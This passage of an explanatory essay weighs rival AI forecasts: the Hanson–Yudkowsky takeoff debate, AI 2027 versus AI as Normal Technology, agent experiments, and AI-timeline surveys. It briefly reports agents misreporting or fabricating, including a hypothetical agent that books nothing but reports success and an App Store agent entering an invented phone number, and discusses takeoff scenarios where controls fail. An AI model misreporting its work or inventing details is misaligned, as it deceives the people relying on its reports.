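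The growth equation above illustrates his idea if y is now the ability of a single AI and its first doubling takes a year. With B at 0, ability doubles every year. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so without physical limits, ability would become infinite in about 3.4 years. With B at −0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and the fifth doubling takes four years. Small differences in B therefore lead to very different futures, and in 2008 nobody had a way to measure B for an AI that redesigned itself.

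Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was far too little to show that natural selection doesn't hit diminishing returns. This seems right. Chimpanzees and humans give only two points on a curve, and many curves fit two points. Human power also owes a lot to language and accumulated culture, so the bigger brain doesn't account for all of the gain.

### How each rejected the other's case

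Yudkowsky objected to reasoning about AI from farming and industry because he thought they resembled it only on the surface. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, from June 2008, he pointed out that a computer chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to show that the transistors would carry it out, not because the chip resembles an abacus. Someone who knows only that two things share one property has little reason to expect them to share another.

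Yudkowsky made the objection more precise in *The Weak Inside View*. He distrusted extending a trend past a change in its causes, and used Moore's law as his example. Human engineers produced that trend, so its pace depends partly on how fast they think. If chip speed doubles every 18 months, chips become about a hundred times faster in ten years. Minds running at a million times human speed would do ten million years of thinking in that decade, and Yudkowsky could not believe that they would still take ten years to make a hundredfold improvement. He thought progress should speed up, but would not say by how much.

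A commenter, Russell, answered that chip designers already relied on computers, and that each generation of chips needed more machine help than the last just to keep the pace steady. Bloom and his colleagues later measured the same pattern of falling research productivity. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to take the disagreement further.

Yudkowsky also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson answered "one or two bits of surprise", which corresponds to a probability between a half (one bit) and a quarter (two bits). So he was far less sure of his pattern than a doubling time quoted to a tenth of a week might suggest.

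Hanson objected that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's concepts. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he rejected the division between surface and deep features. For Hanson, whether a hammer is similar to a mask depends on why someone is asking. The hammer's texture and colour matter for hanging it on a wall, but not for carrying it around. To forecast the arrival of machine minds, Hanson relied on concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he said that researchers had spent decades testing these concepts on other cases. Yudkowsky's main concept, "optimization", had no such record. Hanson's rule, summed up in the title of another post, *Test Near, Apply Far*, was to check an idea on familiar data before relying on it for something remote.

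It's a reasonable demand, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. Economists tested their growth models in economies where humans did the thinking, so a good record there doesn't show whether the models would still work if AI did the thinking. Yudkowsky had no data from such an economy either, so he was asking people to trust a causal argument that nobody had been able to check.

Yudkowsky later complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's set of past cases with its own. Hanson's class contained farming and industry, and suggested a very fast but widely shared boom. Another blogger classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true, so he expected nothing to happen. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolved to human design, which suggested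 that the cautious forecasters would look foolish. Because these classes pointed to different outcomes, someone could claim afterwards, whatever happened, that his had been the right one for AI.

Yudkowsky preferred not to argue over which reference class to use. He said the studies that favour the outside view concern tasks that people repeat, where each new case closely resembles the earlier ones. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they usually did. Hanson's class, by contrast, had about four members with very different causes. Hanson replied that he had not used the outside view to end the discussion, and had kept arguing the details long after June 2008. Participants in a 2023 debate about AI risk started from much the same two positions.

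### Which history discriminates?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI takeoff would be local and sudden or broad. Growth became more than a hundred times faster with the industrial revolution. Both men expected AI to bring another great acceleration, so this fact is about equally likely on either view and doesn't help decide between them.

The other fact is that Britain's lead did not last. Hanson's view makes this likely, say with a probability of 0.9. Yudkowsky could also have expected it, because French and German engineers had the same kind of brain as British ones and could study their machines. If he gives it a probability of 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, and someone who gave a local takeoff a 50% chance would lower it to 47%. The fact would be stronger evidence against a local takeoff if other countries had caught up despite a large gap in intelligence, but there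 was no such gap.

Human evolution is slightly better evidence. A local takeoff requires that small improvements in a mind can matter a great deal, so the gulf between humans and chimpanzees is likely under H1, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. Small improvements can matter that much under H2 too, but H2 also includes worlds where they bring little, so the probability there might be 0.6. Someone who gave H1 a 50% chance would then move to 60%. These numbers are guesses, and Hanson would probably want the 0.6 to be higher, since he counts the arrival of humans among his growth jumps.

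He also had an explanation for why humans came to dominate other species. Chimpanzees could not copy human innovations, whereas AI companies can hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. Human evolution is therefore some evidence that a better mind can be much more powerful, but hardly any evidence that its owner could stop rivals from building one too. Yudkowsky's scenario requires both claims to be true, and he and Hanson disagreed most about the second.

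### What "outside view" covers

Part of the disagreement about method was over the meaning of "outside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that people had stretched the phrase far beyond the method psychologists had tested. They used it for counting similar past cases, but also for drawing analogies, extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Someone could therefore cite the first method's good track record to support any of the others. Kokotajlo quoted someone who told him that, since no one had ever seen an AGI takeoff, the outside view was the only way to understand one. He thought this was backwards, because the method works best when there are many past takeoffs to count.

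Hanson's June 2008 post mixes the outside and inside views. It begins with Kahneman and Lovallo's definition, then draws a trend through a handful of jumps in economic growth and gives a causal explanation of why early leads shrink. That explanation is closer to what most people would call an inside view. If Hanson and Yudkowsky dropped the term "outside view", they would still disagree about whether a pattern in economic growth would survive the replacement of human thinkers and how fast AI companies would copy each other, but they would no longer need to argue about whose method is the respectable one.

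Some readers objected to Kokotajlo's proposal. One wrote that if people give reference classes too much weight, the solution is to tell them so, and that banning a phrase addresses language when the disagreement is about method. That is partly fair, but it's hard to tell people they overuse a method when they use its name to mean several different things.

### Go programs and language models

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It soon won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the result supported his side. A simple system had quickly surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else, which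 he thought should not happen if progress depended on many components from many companies. He acknowledged that most of his case in 2008 had been about self-improvement, which AlphaGo Zero did not demonstrate, since people had designed its learning method.

Hanson interpreted the progress in Go differently. In *How Different AGI Software* he wrote that a small, secretive team can often make a big advance in one product, but that such large advances are rare and most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones. He saw nothing unusual in a breakthrough in a single board game. He also argued that one capable system with a simple design provided little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system would have to be.

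So both men could say that they would have expected AlphaGo Zero, and the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Later events fit Hanson's view somewhat better. DeepMind had published its method, and in May 2018 Facebook released a strong Go program built on the same approach, so the lead that Yudkowsky had pointed to lasted only months. But DeepMind could have kept the method secret, and presumably a company would do so if it expected the method to let it take over the world.

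Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, led to the same disagreement. Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He had not expected such simple designs to generalise so widely, or to improve so fast when developers just added computing power. But he conceded that this changed his picture, because if computing power alone can take AI to human level or beyond, systems might spend some time at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" before any foom, which would give rivals longer to catch up. Several companies have also built models of similar ability, often within months of each other, as someone on Hanson's side would have predicted.

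Neural networks are also an awkward example for Yudkowsky. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* he mocked people who built a network loosely modelled on the brain and expected it to think. He wrote that this would fail unless the network resembled a human brain as closely as human brains resemble each other. That condition was much too strict, since language models are neural networks and are nowhere near that similar to a brain. He could still say that the resemblance alone was never a good reason to expect success, and many brain-like networks did fail.

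Hanson and Yudkowsky read these events differently largely because each focused on what his own view had emphasised. Yudkowsky looked at how simple the systems were and how fast they improved, while Hanson looked at how many groups contributed and how soon others caught up. Neither had written down in 2008 what a Go program or a chatbot would have to do to count as evidence against his view.

METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic is more relevant to their dispute because it concerns AI improving AI, but it doesn't settle it, since Hanson would expect competitors to get similar tools. Hanson would have trouble explaining it if one company's AI sped up its research while its rivals fell further behind every month, and Yudkowsky would if AI did nearly all the research at five companies and they stayed roughly level for years.

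## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed in advance on what would count as evidence against either of them, but the best-known rivals in the current debate have tried to. In April 2025, two weeks after Kokotajlo's group released *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, possibly through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. That summer, people from both sides spent two days looking for a near-term forecast they strongly disagreed on, but didn't find one.

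### Why powerful technologies pay off late

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that a long chain of steps separates a more capable model from any change in how people live, and that each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that AI is weak or about to stop improving. In the slides for a talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the chain with software. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. Individuals then learn to make simple apps with the editor, and people and organisations eventually change their habits to suit it. A better model speeds up the first step but not necessarily the others.

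Factory electrification is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so the work changed little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, but this required new buildings and layouts, and managers who understood them. Electric motors existed in the 1880s, but factory productivity gains did not arrive until the 1920s, according to a wiki entry on the normal technology debate.

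The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam was also slow, doing little for British growth before 1830. In its summary of his work, the IMF (2025) explains that factories had to reorganise and that the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 2% of output and whose productivity rises by 10% a year adds only about 0.2 percentage points to overall growth.

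The internet is a closer comparison because it also runs on software, but even getting access to it took years. People learned to use it while they waited for computers to become cheaper and for websites worth visiting. A new chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this probably makes adoption slightly faster, but they distinguish having access to a capability from using it for something important. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

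Some obstacles to adopting a technology have nothing to do with its quality. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of AI's limits to be of this kind, so they think an AI that improved its own design would not remove them.

Electricity is also only one case, and people who cite it may have chosen it because its effects came slowly. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good choice because it helped economists predict the late gains from information technology. But he would give equal weight to two productivity booms: the one after the Second World War, which wasn't driven by a radical new technology, and the one from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. These cases suggest that productivity can rise without a great invention, and that late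 gains may not last.

### AI that does AI research

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors can accept nearly all of this history. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. OpenBrain only has to change how its own staff work for its AI to become useful, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Each model helps the company build the next one sooner, and during 2027 OpenBrain goes from automating all of its coding to creating superintelligence. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the two essays, contrasts this isolated laboratory with Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, in which researchers depend on feedback from real-world use.

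There is also good reason to expect faster adoption once such a system exists. During electrification, factory owners had to find engineers who could redesign their factories, and that expertise was scarce. An AI that learned and adapted as well as the best humans could do much of a firm's redesign itself. It could study the firm's procedures, write the missing software and teach the staff to use it.

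This case assumes that AI research is limited mainly by the speed of thinking, and that managers and regulators will let AI do the redesigning. If researchers are mostly waiting for computing power or for data from outside the laboratory, faster thinking will help less. The history of electricity is not a direct test of either assumption, because no earlier technology could do research or reorganise a company.

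So slow adoption in the past is weak evidence for either view over the other, because both groups, like Anna and Ben, would have expected it. Slow adoption of today's AI is not much stronger evidence, because Kokotajlo's group also expects it. If most firms in 2027 still use AI for only a few tasks, both groups can say they predicted it.

News about models doesn't help either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, but they called this a mistake. Their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to it. They describe their main claim as a very weak one that many readers find almost tautological. That makes it easy to accept but difficult to test, at least by looking at what new models can do. In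 a footnote, though, they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky described.

### Two days without a disagreement

The workshop took place in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They looked for strong disagreements between the two sides about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that he, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published in Asterisk in November 2025.

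The two groups first agreed on a definition of "strong AGI". In the essay, it means AI systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems, which Carlini and his co-authors nickname "humans in the cloud", could do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both groups accept that AI will be a normal technology, broadly speaking, until strong AGI exists, and that events won't be normal at all if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade.

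That leaves the date as the largest open question. The essay gives median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, each two to four years later than his estimate when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date, but don't expect strong AGI soon. The other forecasts follow much the same pattern, agreeing about this decade and differing widely afterwards.

| Subject | Shared forecast | Remaining disagreement |
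|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | AI may match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How close this brings AI to doing the real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years or take much longer |
| Work | In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Whether people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
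| Overall importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

The flight example concerns reliability. A travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure but won't send a customer to London instead of Paris. An AI might book flights correctly most of the time but occasionally get lost on a website, book nothing, and report that it had succeeded. The essay argues that such rare failures could persist even after AI beats experts on tests of the same kind of task.

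Their agreement is less precise than it looks. They say that AI passing the benchmarks is "possible" and that none of them would be "that surprised" by the flight failures, but they give no probabilities for either. The forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 is also imprecise. If Kokotajlo gave it a 40% chance of arriving by then and Narayanan gave it 1% (both numbers are invented), both could sign that forecast. If strong AGI didn't arrive by then, the odds would shift towards Narayanan's view by a factor of 0.99/0.60, or about 1.7. If it did, they would shift towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of 40. So the two could agree on the most likely outcome and still have a near-term disagreement worth scoring.

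They also agree on a good deal of policy, including independent audits, whistleblower protection and keeping current AI from autonomous control of critical systems. All of them consider alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values and expectations, unsolved. They disagree about other ways of controlling AI, largely because they have different expectations of what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls will help manage AI's effects, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

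### Is AGI a property of a system?

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that whether an AI counts as AGI, strong or otherwise, depends on both the system and its environment. This is partly a choice of words. Imagine an AI that diagnoses illness as well as the best doctors, in a country where only humans may sign prescriptions. Someone who considers only the system will say that it can do a doctor's job but the law won't allow it, while someone who includes the environment will say that it can't do the job there. The two expect the same events and disagree only about how to use the term "AGI".

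Human ability also depends on the environment, including the tools people use. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans to forecast as well as possible, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that he had missed their point, because by human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, not with an unaided brain. A forecasting tournament could test the prediction if both sides specified the team's tools.

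However, changing the terms doesn't resolve the whole dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody will create strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They expect developers to need feedback from the real world, which limits how fast they can improve their systems. This claim about bottlenecks makes sense without the word "AGI".

Suppose a company trains an AI entirely in its own data centres, then places it for a month in each of fifty workplaces it has never encountered, from a customs office to an architect's practice. Would it do as well as a very good new employee in nearly all of them? Kokotajlo's group thinks a company will more likely than not have a system that good within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a system built this way to fail in many of the workplaces. Its developers would then have to study the failures, improve it and try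 again, no faster than the workplaces allowed. People who agreed on the answer would have much less reason to disagree about whether strong AGI can be built in a laboratory, so the replacement question covers a real part of the original dispute.

Self-driving cars are a better reference case for this question than electricity, because their history shows how developers obtained a capability, while the history of electrification mostly shows how people used one they already had. Developers had cars that handled ordinary traffic years before they could safely remove the driver, and they found many of the rare dangers only by driving on public roads. The comparison doesn't settle the question, though. One reader of the joint essay pointed out that the world is already full of sensors and deployed AI systems, so feedback from real use may not be scarce.

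The word "normal" has also caused some trouble. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting gradual progress to AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades. If that is right, the two groups may expect a similar outcome and disagree mainly about how and when it will arrive. But Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict that far ahead, so the interpretation goes beyond what they have said. They have also said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, though it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

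### An app and two rejected papers

Another reader of the joint essay asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research, including the coding and debugging, but people still had to supply the creative ideas and choose the direction. According to the essay, research would speed up somewhat, but the tasks AI couldn't do would limit the overall pace. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI can do the less routine parts of research, and benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring this.

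The CRUX project, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, tries to test such abilities directly. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduces the project and explains why benchmark scores can mislead. Developers can train AI on tasks that evaluators can specify and grade automatically, so high scores may exaggerate what AI can do elsewhere. Low scores can also mislead if an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, fails only because a website requires proof that it is human. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, help it past incidental obstacles and then examine its records in detail.

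For the first experiment, the team asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own virtual computer, email account and developer account. The team was mainly interested in the steps after the programming, such as publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. After two practice runs, the agent built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

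The agent made two notable errors. It could not find login details that the team had already given it, so someone had to intervene, and it put an invented phone number on Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. The team intervened four other times, because of Apple's requirements or faults in the experiment's set-up. The published app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing. The whole process cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on developing and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had approved it.

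This was a single run, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so it doesn't show how well the agent would have answered them. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of external bottlenecks well, because even an agent that worked instantly would have saved only 45 minutes out of ten days. But Kokotajlo's group could reply that an AI company doesn't need Apple's permission to use AI in its own research, which is where they expect the acceleration to start.

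The second experiment bears more directly on that claim. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper had been published, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a conference paper, with $3,000 for use of the model and further credits for computing. A researcher from each original team then reviewed the agent's version.

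The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then claimed that no useful signal existed. Both thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and both noted some minor but interesting findings. The agents also did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments.

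The agents' main weakness was judgement. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas based on small tests, and neither started afresh when the results were poor. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts on request and identified many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems on a repeat of the second task, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

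Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. The median probability they gave for a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and this did not happen. The experiment therefore suggests that the agents were better at engineering than the co-authors had expected, and weak at research, as predicted.

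Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own solutions. Some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence, as they point out. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

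It's also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Agents have already beaten human experts at some narrower tasks where a program can measure every improvement, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that if companies can make most of their progress through such tasks, poor judgement about research questions may not slow them much.

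The rejections are only slightly more likely on the normal technology view. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was still 2029, so he had little reason to expect good independent research in mid-2026. If, to use invented numbers, the probability of two rejections was 0.85 on his view and 0.95 on Narayanan's, the result should barely change anyone's mind. If the only other possible outcome was two acceptances, that outcome would have been three times as likely on Kokotajlo's view. Repeating the experiment with better models could therefore be more informative.

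### The shared forecasts in late 2026

The benchmark forecast has been accurate so far. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". AI has largely mastered even ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the joint essay includes among the tests AI might master. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a set-up that used features designed by OpenAI. Both groups had allowed for such results, so the results support the joint essay's forecast without favouring either side.

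The forecast about everyday tasks is harder to check because it runs to the end of 2029 and the essay doesn't specify a failure rate. The App Store agent did something more complicated than booking a flight, but it also invented a phone number. This roughly matches the essay's description of impressive overall performance with an error that few human assistants would make. Someone would need to repeat a task like this many times to learn whether such errors are becoming rare.

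Other statements in the essay already look doubtful. It describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that cannot work autonomously for long periods. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked for days and did all their own engineering, but they didn't produce acceptable research. This contradicts the essay only if an AI can "work autonomously" without doing the job well.

The essay also forecasts that AI will probably still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Progress in mathematics is some evidence against this. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews ten predictions its author made in January, including that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and the author at first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found the result more ambiguous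 on closer inspection. A mathematical proof is also easier to check than a claim about how language models behave, so success in mathematics is compatible with the two rejected papers. The joint essay's forecast would need to specify whether a theorem counts as science, and how much human help a discovery can involve and still count as independent.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo's group can check its scenario more precisely because it contains numbers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the scenario's least accurate predictions was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly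 higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the group combines its results. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so the group first averages within each category. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The score for METR's time horizons also depends on the baseline. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected version of the group's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as a trajectory the group had originally plotted in error. Publishing these alternatives was fair, but forecasters who grade themselves still have to choose which result to emphasize.

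If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both ranges assume that the later part of the scenario is right apart from its timing. Most of the 2025 predictions cover the period before AI is supposed to transform research, so checking them can show whether the group is good at forecasting ordinary progress, but not whether the acceleration will happen.

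The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that agents would be impressive but unreliable. But it had expected other companies to trail the leader by three to nine months, and it found that the leading American companies were no more than about two months apart. That small gap is closer to what Hanson would have predicted than to Yudkowsky's single runaway project.

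Nobody can calculate a comparable score for Narayanan and Kapoor. When Kokotajlo's side asks them what 2035 or 2045 will look like, they reply that such scenarios make sense only within that side's worldview, and that people's choices could lead to very different futures. They have a point about social effects. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, largely wrong about its effects on society. Still, forecasters who give few dates and numbers will have few recorded errors, so the 65% isn't a reason to prefer Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

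The most useful prediction in *AI 2027* still to be checked is that, by the end of 2026, AI will make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast as it would otherwise be. When the group graded its predictions in February, it thought this one was behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that progress may have caught up with the prediction. METR estimates that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

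The two figures do not measure exactly the same thing, because researchers already used some AI during METR's earlier period, and the wide range around METR's estimate includes a much smaller effect. The joint essay predicts that research will accelerate "but not dramatically" before strong AGI, and a doubling would be hard to classify by that standard. Kokotajlo could call it the start of the process he described. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, but they have not said how large a speed-up would count.

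## Survey questions whose wording moves the date

Carlini, Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their co-authors agreed on a meaning for "strong AGI" before they compared forecasts. Survey respondents get a few sentences of definition and enter a number, and nobody checks how they understood the definition. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each survey asked about human-level AI using two different wordings, and the answers to the two were decades apart.

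### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about the full automation of labour, which arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and at lower cost. Both definitions excluded anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

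The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random to large groups, so chance differences between the groups, such as more sceptical researchers getting the question about occupations, can't plausibly explain the 69-year gap.

The definitions don't explain the gap either. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to the family. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people does all of these, and anything left over, such as deciding what to do first, is also a task. HLMI therefore seems to imply full automation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues make much the same point and write that they don't know what accounts for the gap.

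One difference they list between the questions is that only people who dated HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, which give an idea of how much this assumption could matter. Among people who gave a probability for the next 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI (all tasks) and 2% for all occupations. For disruption alone to explain the gap, respondents would have had to think it about 93% likely, and few of them can have believed that.

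The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. Having just thought of a hard case, such as a choreographer or a bishop, they may have given a later date than people who read "every task" and thought of ordinary tasks. If so, the later date may be the more considered one. AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the last task to be automated before they estimate a date for HLMI.

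Respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction, because "occupation" brings to mind employers and trade unions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published in April by the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question asked only about feasibility. Language models drafted most of the review and human researchers checked it. If the mistake survived that process, a busy researcher answering the survey could easily make it too.

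Another of AI Impacts' questions gives some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But machines can't do "every task" until the slowest area reaches human level, which would take longer than the median.

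### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half received fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Both forms collect the same information, since anyone who thinks the chance reaches 50% in 2043 should answer 50% if asked about 2043.

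The form of the question made a large difference. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away when people named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it is about. Adamczewski shows the same effect for one occupation, retail sales. People asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median of 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

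The median raw answers for the two main questions were:

| What respondents gave | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

One guess is that people tend to give modest numbers, which imply a late date when the question asks for a probability and an early date when it asks for a number of years. The form of the answer moved the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined date fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That fall still looks real, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. Even the form that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

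The headline dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski found that the individual curves' probabilities for full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0 and 1. So 2116 is the year when the average of two opposed camps crosses 50%, and few individuals hold a view close to that average.

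Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as versions of one and pool the answers. With medians instead of averages, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%, so the pooled curve hides a great deal of disagreement. He pools the answers because readers otherwise pick the date they like. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either question. Six of those gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts had earlier admitted, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, that its headline date was biased because it left out the question about full automation of labour.

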